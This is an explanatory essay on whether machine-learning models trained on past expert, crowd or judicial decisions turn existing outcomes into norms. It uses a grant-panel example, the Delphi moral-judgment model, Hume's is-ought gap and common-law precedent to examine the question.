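# Does machine learning trained on past expert decisions turn existing outcomes into norms?

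## How a model learns from expert decisions, and why this raises a problem

Some computer systems that make or advise on decisions learn from cases already decided by people such as judges, ethicists, arbitrators or admissions committee members. Their builders collect past cases and the answers people gave, rather than writing down what makes a claim well founded or an applicant deserving. A program then works out a formula that reproduces those answers and extends to new cases. When the people were experts, this looks like a sensible way to pass on a skill that nobody can fully put into words. Critics object that past decisions are facts about what happened, and that anyone who uses the model as a guide to what should happen next seems to treat those decisions as correct just because someone made them. The force of this accomplished-fact objection depends on what exactly the model learns,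 which takes a little mathematics to explain.

### What training does

The method is called supervised learning. It starts from a list of cases. Each case has features, which are recorded facts such as an applicant's income, and a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce. For yes-or-no decisions, the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The quantity the model predicts, such as whether the panel approves an application, is called its target. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns features into a prediction. A loss function measures how bad a wrong prediction is, and the program adjusts the numbers to make the average loss over the training cases as small as possible.

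A common loss is squared error. If the label is Y and the prediction is a, the loss is (Y − a)². Now suppose that many cases share the same features x but carry different labels, as happens whenever decision makers disagree, or attend to something that nobody wrote down. Which single prediction does best across all of them? The expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − a)²

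The first part is the variance, which measures how much the labels differ from one another and does not depend on a. The second part is zero when a equals E[Y | X = x], the average label among cases with features x, and positive otherwise. So the best prediction is this average, which lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University call the "true or optimal regression function". When the labels are ones and zeros, the average is the share of ones. A real model only approximates this average because it has limited data to work from.

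The formula has no term for whether a label was right. An approval that a panel agonised over and one that a clerk entered by mistake are both recorded as 1. Squared error also has no term for ethics, so it makes no assumption about ethics. *Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023) therefore goes a little too far in stating that machine behaviour "implicitly assumes" that whatever the system does is ethical. A current language model can explain the difference between a descriptive statement, which is about what is the case, and a normative one, which is about what ought to be done, but this ability does not add a term for ethics to the loss.

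### A grant panel

In an invented example, a charity's panel decides 1,000 applications for hardship grants, 500 from district A and 500 from district B, and all the applicants are equally needy. The panel approves 350 applications from A (70%) and 200 from B (40%). The charity then trains a model on these decisions, with need and district as the features. Since need is the same for everyone, the applicants differ only by district. The model returns an approval probability of 0.70 for every applicant in A and 0.40 for every applicant in B.

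The scores accurately summarise what the panel did. The problem arises when the charity needs a yes or no for each applicant and takes the obvious step of approving everyone who scores above 0.5. This turns the panel's tendency to favour A into a rule. Everyone in A now gets a grant and no one in B does, whereas the panel gave grants to 200 applicants from B.

The cut-off does well by the usual standard, which is agreement with the experts' decisions. Applied to the original applications, it agrees with the panel on 650 of 1,000 cases, made up of the 350 approvals in A and the 300 refusals in B. No other rule based on district and need can be expected to do better. The charity could instead preserve the panel's approval rates by drawing lots, giving each applicant in A a 70% chance and each applicant in B a 40% chance, but this would agree with the panel on only about 550 cases. A builder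 who wants to match the experts' decisions as often as possible will therefore choose the cut-off, even though the experts never followed that rule.

Cut-offs also have theoretical support. Course notes from the University of Toronto cite a theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues that the decision rule with the lowest total expected cost is always a single threshold on the true probability. But the notes apply it to the probability that a defendant will reoffend, which is harmful in itself. The grant model estimates the probability that the panel would approve an application, so a high estimate is a reason to fund the application only to the extent that the panel's approval would be.

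Two obvious fixes would not help much in practice. The charity could drop the cut-off and fund the 550 highest scorers, the same number of people the panel funded, but it would then give 500 grants in A and 50 in B. Or it could remove the district from the features. That works in this simplified example, because every applicant then scores 0.55, but real application forms include postcodes and the names of schools and landlords, from which a model can largely infer the district. Notes for a Stanford course, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make a similar point about race and ZIP codes.

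### What a label can stand for

The labels in the grant example record what the panel did. They could instead record experts' views of what ought to be done, if the charity asked experienced grant officers to read each file and say whether the applicant should receive money. They could also record what happened afterwards, if the charity waited a year and noted whether the household had kept its home. All three kinds of label would be columns of ones and zeros in the spreadsheet, and the training procedure would be the same for each.

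The three labels can differ for a single family. Suppose the panel refuses the application because the month's money has run out. A grant officer reads the file and thinks the family should have had the grant. The family keeps its home anyway, because a relative pays the rent. The label is 0 for the panel's decision, 1 for the officer's judgment and 1 for the outcome.

In *AI, Hume and a guillotine* (2021), the legal scholar Francisco de Abreu Duarte describes an algorithm that learned from past decisions to evaluate PhD candidates. Its training data were thousands of earlier applications, including photographs, that someone had sorted into successful and unsuccessful. It identified three marks of a good candidate: high grades, a place at a top university, and being white. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) instead opens its discussion with questions about later outcomes: "Will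 this person commit violence? Will this student succeed?" Systems that learn from people's ethical choices are harder to classify. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes one, by Noothigattu and colleagues, that aggregates human decisions in ethical cases to decide new ones. A choice made at a researcher's request is probably closer to an opinion about what ought to be done than to a record of what was done.

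Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito (2023), in *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?*, distinguish three questions that people can use a model's output to answer: what happened, what will happen, and what to do. The question people ask need not match what the training labels record. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of how research on language technology uses moral concepts, reports a mismatch throughout two groups of papers, in which researchers train a model on descriptive data and then expect normative judgments from it.

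One such dispute concerned Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021 and that gives verdicts on moral questions. They called it a model of descriptive ethics and denied that it was a normative system. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model which generates moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". This is hard to dispute when the output is that pregnant women shouldn't drink coffee. The paper also argues that someone who describes a population's moral views expects them to conflict and can report the conflict as a percentage, which is of little use to someone who wants a verdict. The same problem arises with averages, since 0.70 can describe the panel without settling whether this applicant ought to get a grant.

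Experts can contribute to the training data in different ways. Often they just decide cases in the course of their work. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, point out that many legal datasets consist of judgments, so that several of the models built on them "are models of judges". Experts can also select cases, as when a senior officer goes through the panel's 1,000 decisions and keeps the 300 she thinks were decided well. Or they can label the cases afresh, ignoring what the panel decided. A panel that refuses an application is not recommending the refusal as an example to others, but an officer who selects that refusal for a training set comes much closer to doing so.

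### The objection step by step

With these distinctions in place, the accomplished-fact objection runs as follows.

1. The labels record what experts decided in past cases.
2. For a new case, a model trained on these labels returns an estimate of the average past decision in cases with the same recorded features.
3. People use this output to settle what they ought to do in the new case.
4. Their use of it is justified only if the **bridge premise** is true: what experts on average decided in cases of a certain kind is what people ought to decide in the next case of that kind.
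5. Neither the labels nor the training gives any support to the bridge premise.
6. So, unless someone supports the bridge premise from elsewhere, people who use the model in this way treat past outcomes as correct merely because they occurred.

Put less formally, they give their blessing to the accomplished fact.

Premise 1 specifies which systems are at issue, and premise 2 is the result about squared error. Premise 3 has to be about people. De Abreu Duarte writes that the machine in his example only extracts "an is from another is": the chosen candidates were white, so the next chosen candidate will probably be white. He places the hidden "ought" in the decision to use that prediction for admissions. This seems right, so if there is a fallacy, the admissions office commits it rather than the algorithm. Premise 5 applies David Hume's thesis that claims about what ought to be do not follow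 from claims only about what is.

The accomplished-fact objection applies even when the past decisions were fair. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito ask how a system that has learned only from a "highly unjust status quo" could ever act justly, and much of the criticism takes that form. It is a good question, but it doesn't arise where the status quo is fair. Suppose the panel had approved 40% in A and 70% in B. The same training and the same cut-off would have shut out A, with the same rate of agreement. The procedure's results depend on whatever the panel decided, so even when they are good, the credit belongs to the panel.

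A user who replaces past decisions with another kind of label still needs a bridge premise, but a different one. If the labels are fresh expert opinions, the user has to assume that people ought to do what these experts think they ought to do. If the labels record a later event, the user has to assume that the event is worth bringing about or preventing, and that the decision should depend on it. Both assumptions may be easier to defend than the one needed for past decisions, but they are still normative.

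### Older relatives

People treated what is usual as obligatory long before machine learning. In 1900, Georg Jellinek, a German-Austrian theorist of public law, called this the "normative power of the factual". He wanted to know how something that is not law becomes law. According to *The Normative Force of the Factual* (Bersier Ladavac, Bezemek and Schauer, 2019), his answer starts from a human tendency to infer rules from recurring events. People come to see a practice as a norm, and then treat a departure from it as a transgression. Jellinek even used the idea to explain revolutions, which made it a provocation to political science, according to the publisher's account of *Georg Jellinek und die klassische Staatslehre* (Kersten, 2000).

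Jellinek's thesis explains why people come to regard a practice as binding, but it does not show that they are right to, so it cannot serve as a bridge premise. If he was right about the psychology, though, premise 3 of the objection is unsurprising. A charity's staff who see 0.40 beside every application from B may soon think of B as a district that does not qualify.

Lawyers have two maxims that are in tension. *Ex factis jus oritur* means that law arises from facts, and *ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong. International lawyers use both, as circumstances require, and the International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project shows how the two can be reconciled. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks on the Danube. In 1989, Hungary abandoned works it was responsible for. Czechoslovakia built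 a substitute, known as Variant C, and began operating it in October 1992, diverting the river. The Court found that Hungary had not been entitled to abandon the works and that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to operate the substitute.

But by then there was a dam at Čunovo. The Court held that the treaty was still in force and that Variant C "should be made to conform to it", with Hungary taking part on an equal footing in its operation, management and benefits. Each side also owed the other compensation unless they agreed otherwise. The Court could leave the dam in place without accepting that its existence had settled who was entitled to what, because the judges had a treaty to judge the dam against. A charity that has only its panel's past decisions has no comparable standard.

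### Where the two sides part

People who favour learning from experts need not defend the bridge premise for every expert decision. They need only defend the claims that past decisions are good evidence of what ought to be done, that training does not spoil that evidence, and that people can still change course once the model is in use. Each claim is open to dispute, and the disputes differ enough to need separate treatment.

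A recorded decision can depend on circumstances as well as the panel's judgment. The 40% in district B might reflect the panel's considered view of those applications, but it might also reflect a budget that had run low by the time B's files came up. In that case, the charity can learn very little from the refusals about who ought to receive a grant.

Whether a model keeps or removes experts' errors depends on whether those errors are noise, which varies from one decision or decision maker to the next, or bias, which runs the same way across decisions. If one panel member is harsh before lunch and another is harsh after it, averaging over hundreds of cases will largely cancel the difference, and the model may well be more consistent than any of the people it learned from. If the whole panel leans against B, averaging does not reduce the gap of 30 percentage points, and the cut-off then widens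 it to 100.

Finally, does using the model make it harder to depart from past outcomes? This question takes a special form in courts, where an earlier decision can be a precedent that later judges must follow or at least take into account. It also applies to the charity. Suppose the charity lets the model decide for a year and then retrains it on that year's decisions. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output shapes its next training data. Every label from A is now 1 and every label from B is 0, so the new model returns 1.00 for A and 0.00 for B. Unless someone has kept the older file, the charity has no record that its panel used to approve two in five applicants from B.

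## The view that past decisions cannot show what ought to be decided

The fifth premise of the accomplished-fact objection was that neither the labels nor the training supports the bridge premise. It comes from David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers have since turned the complaint into a rule of logic. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), Kim, Donaldson and Hooker adopt a version by the philosopher Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The word "relevantly" excludes conclusions that contain an "ought" but give nobody a reason to act. For example, "it is raining" implies "either it is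 raining or you ought to give to charity".

In the grant example, the premise that the panel refused 60% of applications from district B is non-normative, so it does not follow that the charity ought to refuse this application from district B.

### The naturalistic-fallacy charge

Kim and colleagues apply the rule to value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. They distinguish two meanings of "values": what people in fact prize, and ethical principles. A researcher can discover what people prize by watching them, but inferring ethical principles from such observations alone is what Kim and colleagues call the naturalistic fallacy. (G. E. Moore coined the phrase in 1903 for a different supposed mistake, defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasantness, but many writers now use it for any unsupported step from "is" to "ought".) In their example,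 someone concludes that dishonesty is ethical from the single premise that few people are honest. The inference would be just as invalid with a plausible conclusion, as in "Most people are honest, so honesty is ethical".

Adding a premise can make an invalid argument valid, and Kim and colleagues consider an obvious candidate: "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values." They call it "unacceptable on its face". Most people cheat a little, according to research they cite, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. A machine that reflected those preferences and values would also cheat a little, and in a slave-owning society it would help to keep slaves.

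Designers can choose the examples a machine learns from, as Kim and colleagues accept, so they need not train it on slave owners. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned good behaviour because those pedestrians behaved well, and on a crowded street in New York it might have learned to jostle people instead. But if designers pick the pedestrians for their good behaviour, the norm comes from the designers, who should then state the principle they used and defend it to everyone else. Likewise, the senior grant officer who keeps the 300 decisions she thinks the panel got right has supplied an "ought", and people can ask her to justify it.

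Leaving things out of the data does not avoid the choice either. The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, has collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers used the responses to infer how much weight people in a region give to saving the young rather than the old, or women rather than men. The scenarios left out race. Kim and colleagues argue that the result is bad anthropology, because it omits prejudices people really have, and bad ethics, because nobody has assessed the preferences that remain. This seems right, though a designer could answer the second objection by assessing those preferences.

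### Delphi and its crowd

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Delphi, a model that gives verdicts on moral questions, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Delphi is small by current standards and mainly of historical interest, but the two sides argued about it in unusual detail. Its makers described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, and in a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

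Delphi's labels came from crowds rather than ethicists. Jiang and colleagues compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgments on everyday situations, from earlier datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, often from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the judgments, and most of those whose backgrounds are on record were educated, white and American. People made fewer than 1.7 million judgments, because the researchers created some of the entries with partly automatic rules. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new sentence as one to disagree with.

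Delphi returns a verdict on a short description of an act. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On examples it had not seen in training, Delphi scored 92.8%, against 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two of OpenAI's general language models. The 2021 preprint describes the 92.8% as the rate at which Delphi predicted "the correct judgment", while the 2025 article describes it as the rate at which Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels. The later description is the accurate one. The test could not have revealed the crowdworkers' mistakes, because a model that corrected one would have scored lower.

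Visitors to the website soon found strange answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts answers that spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but spending $15 billion was wasteful. Visitors could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and shortly afterwards made visitors tick three boxes before asking a question.

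*A Word on Machine Ethics* disputed the claim that Delphi was only descriptive. It grew into a peer-reviewed paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), by Talat, Blix and colleagues. They argue that a moral judgment ranks some states of the world above others, so anyone who issues one is prescribing. They also argue that a model that only describes people's views would not need a "moral textbook", the phrase Jiang and colleagues used for their data.

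A statement worded as a moral judgment can be a description. An anthropologist who writes that in a certain town it is rude to point at people is describing the town. Readers could take Delphi's outputs the same way, as short for "American crowdworkers would call this rude". If Talat and colleagues mean that no sentence of this form can be a report, they go too far. But Delphi's verdicts came with no mention of whose view they were, and many of the published examples were questions about what someone should do.

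Talat and colleagues' second argument concerns averaging. In a famous contest, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality as the same sort of question is a category error, because moral judgments cannot be checked the way a scale can confirm an ox's weight. Their example is anti-Roma prejudice, which most people hold in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on crowd judgments there could reproduce.

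The example is stronger than the claim about category errors because it works even if moral questions have true answers. Averaging cancels only the errors on which people differ, so a prejudice that most of the crowd shares would remain. Talat and colleagues, who call the method "populism without democracy", add that societies came to reject slavery through disagreement and debate, and that a model gives dissenters no one to debate with.

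### How Delphi's authors answered

In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues maintain that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments rather than to prescribe a moral truth, and that they released the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its contents. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics could start from patterns in the considered judgments of many people. By 1971, Rawls held that principles of justice must also correct those judgments, since people can share a prejudice. He called this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the half of this process that starts from people's judgments.

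The researchers' own test for bias relied on a moral assumption that they did not get from the Norm Bank. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, but with only 0.2% when the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights. They attribute the difference to a tension between the current world and an ideal one. If so, some of the 1.3% may not have been mistakes, since some governments do deny people some of these rights, and a purely descriptive model should reflect that. To count every disagreement as bias, the researchers had to assume, rightly, that all groups should have all the rights in the Declaration.

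They then tried two fixes. First, they collected new crowd judgments on 78,131 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. The error rates fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Crowdworkers still supplied the labels, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more of them. Second, they added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank, which means that with the rules the model agreed with the crowd slightly less often.

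Jiang and colleagues started from crowd judgments partly to keep their own values out of the model, but they eventually added some of those values. They also state that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to people's ethical decisions, and they leave theorists and society to debate whether a successor could be. So they do not assert the bridge premise, and their critics' complaint applies to anyone who uses Delphi as if they did.

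### The same step in other research

Other researchers took the same step. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* surveys 92 papers on moral concepts in language-technology research, 61 of which do not define the moral terms they use. Theories from moral psychology, which studies how people actually judge, appear in 59 papers, and ethical theories in only 26. The survey names eleven papers whose authors say they are doing descriptive or applied ethics but whose models produce judgments on new situations. The eleven include Delphi and three of the datasets that Jiang and colleagues drew on, so they are not independent of one another. The survey also excluded work on judicial decisions, so its counts do not show how common the step is in law.

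The survey recommends that researchers name the ethical theory a model relies on. This would make the bridge premise explicit, although it would not show that the theory is true. Researchers do not seem to have widely followed this advice. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that they still often leave normative concepts unspecified and rarely give theoretical reasons for their design choices.

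A fast-growing literature tests general-purpose language models on moral questions, and most of it scores them as Delphi was scored, by comparing their judgments with a reference standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), survey 69 such papers and find that 52 do this, with standards ranging from crowd labels to expert opinions. They argue that a moral "ground truth" is unattainable outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They propose asking instead whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, and whether the model can justify them and stay consistent across similar cases. This proposal also needs a bridge premise, because someone has to decide which range is acceptable, but that premise is more modest than "the crowd is right".

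### If ethicists supply the labels

Kim and colleagues examine a system by Anderson and Anderson that learned from the intuitions of professional ethicists, who might seem to be better judges than a crowd. In each training case, the ethicists indicated how far each possible action satisfied or violated certain duties, and which action was preferable. The program then searched for a general principle that fitted their answers. Anderson and Anderson followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are "the data of ethics", much as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science.

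Kim and colleagues consider Anderson and Anderson's approach one of the better attempts to avoid the naturalistic fallacy, and they interpret it in two ways. On the first reading, Anderson and Anderson simply assume that ethicists' intuitions tend to agree with valid ethical principles. Kim and colleagues argue that nobody can check this assumption without already knowing the valid principles, and that anyone who knows them may as well use them directly. They also doubt that the assumption is true, since ethicists notoriously disagree and research suggests that their intuitions differ little from other people's.

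On the other interpretation, Anderson and Anderson accept all of Ross's theory, including his view that rightness is a non-natural property. Careful people can perceive this property, roughly as they perceive that a contradiction cannot be true. Since the ethicist perceives what is right, no one has to infer it from a fact about her. But many philosophers find such properties mysterious, and it is unclear what a builder should do when two careful ethicists perceive different things.

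The argument for skipping the ethicists is too hasty, because a person can test expert judgement without already knowing all of ethics. A person can check a thermometer in melting ice and in boiling water, and then trust it at temperatures in between. Similarly, a charity might know its principles well enough to recognise the clear cases, check that its grant officers get those right, and then rely on the officers where the principles conflict or don't cover the case. Success on the clear cases would be some evidence, though not proof, that the officers are reliable on hard ones.

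Disagreement is the more serious problem. Snoswell and colleagues cite List and Pettit (2002) on how a group's combined judgments can be inconsistent even when each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose three grant officers agree that an applicant should get a grant if and only if the need is urgent and no other fund will help. They judge one application as follows.

| | Is the need urgent? | Will every other fund refuse? | Should the applicant get a grant? |
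|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Officer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer follows the rule, but the majority answers break it. A model trained on the majority answer to each question would learn all three and so give inconsistent answers. The applicant gets nothing if the charity trains only on the last column, but gets a grant if it trains on the first two and applies the rule to the results. The officers' answers do not settle which method is right, so the charity has to make a normative choice even though experts supplied every label. This leaves open whether the experts' authority could justify relying on their labels at all.

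### Whether more data would help

In *The Specification Trap* (2026, first appeared December 2025), Spizzirri argues that even a large body of past decisions cannot settle what ought to be done. Someone who picks option A over option B may be acting on a deep conviction or a whim, copying other people, or misunderstanding the options, and the record looks the same in every case. According to Spizzirri, no amount of extra behavioural data can resolve this ambiguity, because it is between what people chose and what they ought to choose.

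The conclusion is right, but these examples don't quite support it. Whether a choice came from conviction or from a whim is a fact about the chooser, and more data could help establish it. A researcher could ask her, or offer her the same choice again next week. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the distinction missing here, between the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, which data can help with, and the normative problem of deciding what a system should aim at.

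The grant panel better illustrates the normative one. If the charity treats its 500 files from district B as a sample of how the panel decides, it can estimate the 40% approval rate there with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. With 5 million files, the standard error would fall to about 0.02 percentage points, but the charity would be no closer to knowing whether the panel should approve 40% of these applications.

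Spizzirri also considers a better reply, which is that builders may not need to derive a norm from data, because they can assume one and use the data only to fit it. Assistance games work this way. The system assumes that a person has a utility function, meaning a numerical score for every outcome, and learns the scores from her behaviour. Spizzirri answers that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". In his view, modelling what people value as a utility function already takes a normative position, and a mistaken one. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, which would mean that no single score can represent them.

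Relocating the gap is less of a fault than it sounds. Any valid argument from facts to an "ought" must have a normative premise somewhere, and people can at least inspect and dispute an assumption that the builder has stated. Suppose the charity assumes that it ought to rank applicants by how much rent they owe and how many dependants they have:

score = rent owed + w × number of dependants

It uses the panel's decisions only to estimate w, the amount of unpaid rent that the panel treated as equal to one extra dependant. The assumption excludes district as a reason in its own right, whatever the panel did. The argument still needs a bridge premise, that the panel's usual trade-off between rent and dependants was right, but this assumes much less than the premise that the panel's decisions were right. Someone who agrees with Berlin might object to adding the two quantities at all, which would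 be a substantial objection that does not depend on Hume. Spizzirri's answer therefore depends on Berlin's view, which philosophers still dispute.

He also limits his thesis to what he calls closed specifications, which have stopped changing in response to the process they govern. He accepts that these are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside, and a grant model supervised by officers could be such a tool. But keeping a specification open would not by itself answer Hume, because a model that updates every night on new decisions only takes in more facts. The people who revise it would also have to ask whether those decisions were right.

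### What the is-ought argument establishes

Hume's rule applies to every practical use of information. A forecast of rain does not by itself entail that anyone ought to take an umbrella, since the argument also needs a bridge premise such as "you ought to stay dry". Forecasts are still useful for deciding what to do. Likewise, the is-ought argument shows that people who act on a model of past decisions need a bridge premise, but not that every such premise is false.

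Critics need arguments about a particular bridge premise to show that it is false. The examples of slavery and petty cheating refute the claim that machines ought to reflect whatever people do, but not the narrower claim that a charity ought to treat new applicants as its most careful officers treated similar ones. Someone who rejects the narrower claim has to find fault with the officers or with the comparison between the cases.

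For some subjects, what most people do nearly determines what one ought to do. If everyone in a corridor keeps to the right, a robotic wheelchair ought to keep right too, or it will get in people's way. The bridge premise is that one ought to follow a harmless convention on which others rely, and hardly anyone would deny it. Much the same holds for manners, which many entries in the Norm Bank concern. Delphi classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though people there consider it offensive. Crowdworkers in India would probably have supplied the right label, so the fault lay in the choice of crowd. Choosing a different crowd does not help when the question is how to treat a minority that most people in the crowd despise.

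*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard. The same could be true of past decisions, but they would count as evidence only if there were some reason to think that the people who made them were responding to the things that matter. The critics can fairly ask for that reason, and a high rate of agreement with the labels does not provide it. But the critics also have to defend their own standards, such as the principles of generalisation, utility and autonomy against which Kim and colleagues would test proposed actions.

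## The view that predicting past rulings would freeze the law

Some of the most serious objections to training on past decisions come from lawyers and from researchers who work on legal texts. They argue that judges use earlier rulings to change the law as well as to repeat it, and that a system that only predicted rulings would stop that change. They raise these objections even though courts seem like the best place to learn from past decisions. Legal systems themselves supply part of the bridge premise, since an English or American judge can often say that the law requires her to decide as an earlier court did.

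### How courts make and change law

England, the United States, Australia and India have common-law systems, in which a ruling settles a dispute and also becomes a precedent for later judges. Lower courts must follow the rule a higher court relied on rather than the bare result, so a judge first has to work out what that rule was, and lawyers often disagree about it.

Two old cases about wild animals show how this works. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), an English court sided with a man who caught ducks on his own decoy pond, after another man had fired guns to scare them away. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), a New York court decided who owned a fox. Post had been chasing it with hounds across wild land when Pierson, who could see the hunt, killed it and carried it off. The majority distinguished *Keeble*, meaning that they declined to apply it because of a relevant difference between the cases,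 which was that Keeble's ducks were on his own pond. Pierson kept the fox, and the decision gave later courts a rule that chasing a wild animal does not by itself make it yours.

A court can also overrule a precedent, declaring that it was wrong or no longer holds, so that it stops being binding. The US Supreme Court held in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) that the Constitution protected a right to abortion, and it overruled that decision in 2022. Lower courts cannot overrule the precedents of courts above them. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says that if the law compels her to create a bad precedent, she will "hold [her] nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the court above to reconsider.

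Civil-law countries such as France, Germany, Japan and China rely mainly on statutes. Past rulings there do not become binding law, as Valvoda and colleagues explain, but they carry some weight because courts try to apply the law consistently. A model of past rulings would therefore have a weaker claim to authority in a civil-law court. It would also go out of date whenever the legislature amended a statute.

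### Looking back and laying down a rule

Bench-Capon argues in *Legal Cases* that machine learning looks backwards while case law looks forwards. A program learns to classify cases that courts have already decided, whereas a judge with a hard case makes a rule to decide it and intends the rule to constrain later courts. The rule should be consistent with the earlier cases, but the judge may achieve this by picking out a feature that nobody had treated as important before.

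A more recent dispute about possession, which Bench-Capon has also studied, illustrates the difference. In 2001, a baseball fan named Alex Popov got his glove on a record-breaking home-run ball before a crowd knocked him down, and Patrick Hayashi picked the ball up. In *Popov v Hayashi* (2002), a California judge ordered them to sell it and split the money. In the duck and fox cases, one side had won outright. A model trained on such cases, with 1 for a win by the pursuer and 0 for a win by the other side, might have returned 0.5 for the baseball. That would have been an estimate that each man was equally likely to win, not a recommendation that each should get half.

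Bench-Capon also argues that statistical success is the wrong test. Researchers count a prediction program as successful at about 80% accuracy, but nobody would accept a court that decided a fifth of its cases wrongly. A new rule also can't be checked against an independent fact, because the decision itself settles how later cases should come out. The rule succeeds if the relevant people endorse it and it survives appeal.

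This last point slightly supports the other side. If a rule is good law because a court with the right authority laid it down and others accepted it, a machine's rule could be good law too, provided that a legislature had given the machine that authority. Bench-Capon is right that a prediction is not a ruling, and the distinction is important, but he does not show that a machine could never make a ruling. He was writing about classifiers, whereas a current language model can draft a new rule and an argument for it.

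His remark that the order of cases matters in law is a stronger objection to systems that do only predict. Suppose that courts have rejected a certain kind of claim 200 times, and the highest court then overrules the old rule and allows such a claim. Lower courts must now allow these claims too. But a model that minimises squared error over all 201 rulings returns the average, 1/201, or about 0.005, because it gives every ruling equal weight. If the lower courts follow the new rule and the builders retrain the model after every ruling, the average passes 0.5 only after another 200 claims succeed. If the lower courts follow the model instead, the average never passes 0.5. Even someone who regards a long run of similar rulings as a kind of statistical precedent has to account for a later ruling that overturns them.

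The builders could fix the model by deleting the 200 old cases, but they would have to know which cases the landmark ruling displaced, and this can be a difficult legal question. Older programs that explicitly represent the reasons in each precedent avoid the problem of old cases outnumbering the landmark. HYPO, the best known of these programs, used fewer than 30 cases.

A language model can also avoid it in principle, since it can read the overruling judgment. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether models could identify which US Supreme Court cases overruled which. The models did poorly on opinions from earlier eras and relied on shortcuts, such as the fact that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one. The test should have been fairly easy, because it used cases in which the Court explicitly said it was overruling a precedent. The models dated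 from 2025 or earlier, and it looks like better ones could overcome this failure.

### What a model would need to be able to do

Valvoda and colleagues describe models trained on judgments as models of judges. They stress that a common-law judge is partly a lawmaker, who has to reinterpret old precedents in light of current social needs. They argue that a system trained on past legal material is likely to be backward-looking and so unable to do this. They use *Roe* as an example of a case that required moral and political judgment as well as legal technique.

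Part of this argument is that models lack the abilities the task requires. Valvoda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models were "nowhere close" to having them, and in the version published in 2024 that models were still "too far away". They wrote that models could not assess witnesses, make controversial moral and political decisions to develop the law, or justify their decisions to the public.

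The claim about justification is now the most outdated. The 2024 paper states that legal models cannot give reasons for their decisions, but language models now give them at any length requested. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor there, said that AI opinions can be difficult to distinguish from human-written ones. He also doubted that the reasons in these opinions actually determine the models' decisions.

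Some legal scholars therefore now argue that models fall short of judges in kind, not just in degree, and that a text that reads like a judgment is not evidence that the model that wrote it has a judge's skills. Judges need social skills to establish the facts, legal skills to assess them, and an understanding of why they decide as they do. On this view, producing better text would not give a model these abilities.

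A convincing opinion is weak evidence of legal skill by itself, since a model could imitate the style without handling the law correctly. Researchers can test for more than style by changing the facts or the precedents and checking whether the ruling changes as it should. Models have done well on some of these tests, described below, so it is hard to maintain that they have no legal skill.

The claim about witnesses is stronger, but it applies mostly to trials. Someone has to decide whether a defendant is lying or remorseful, and Valvoda and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this well from text alone, though they accept that it is hard for human judges too. Appeal courts make most of the important changes to the law, and this skill matters less there because they usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and reconsider only the legal arguments.

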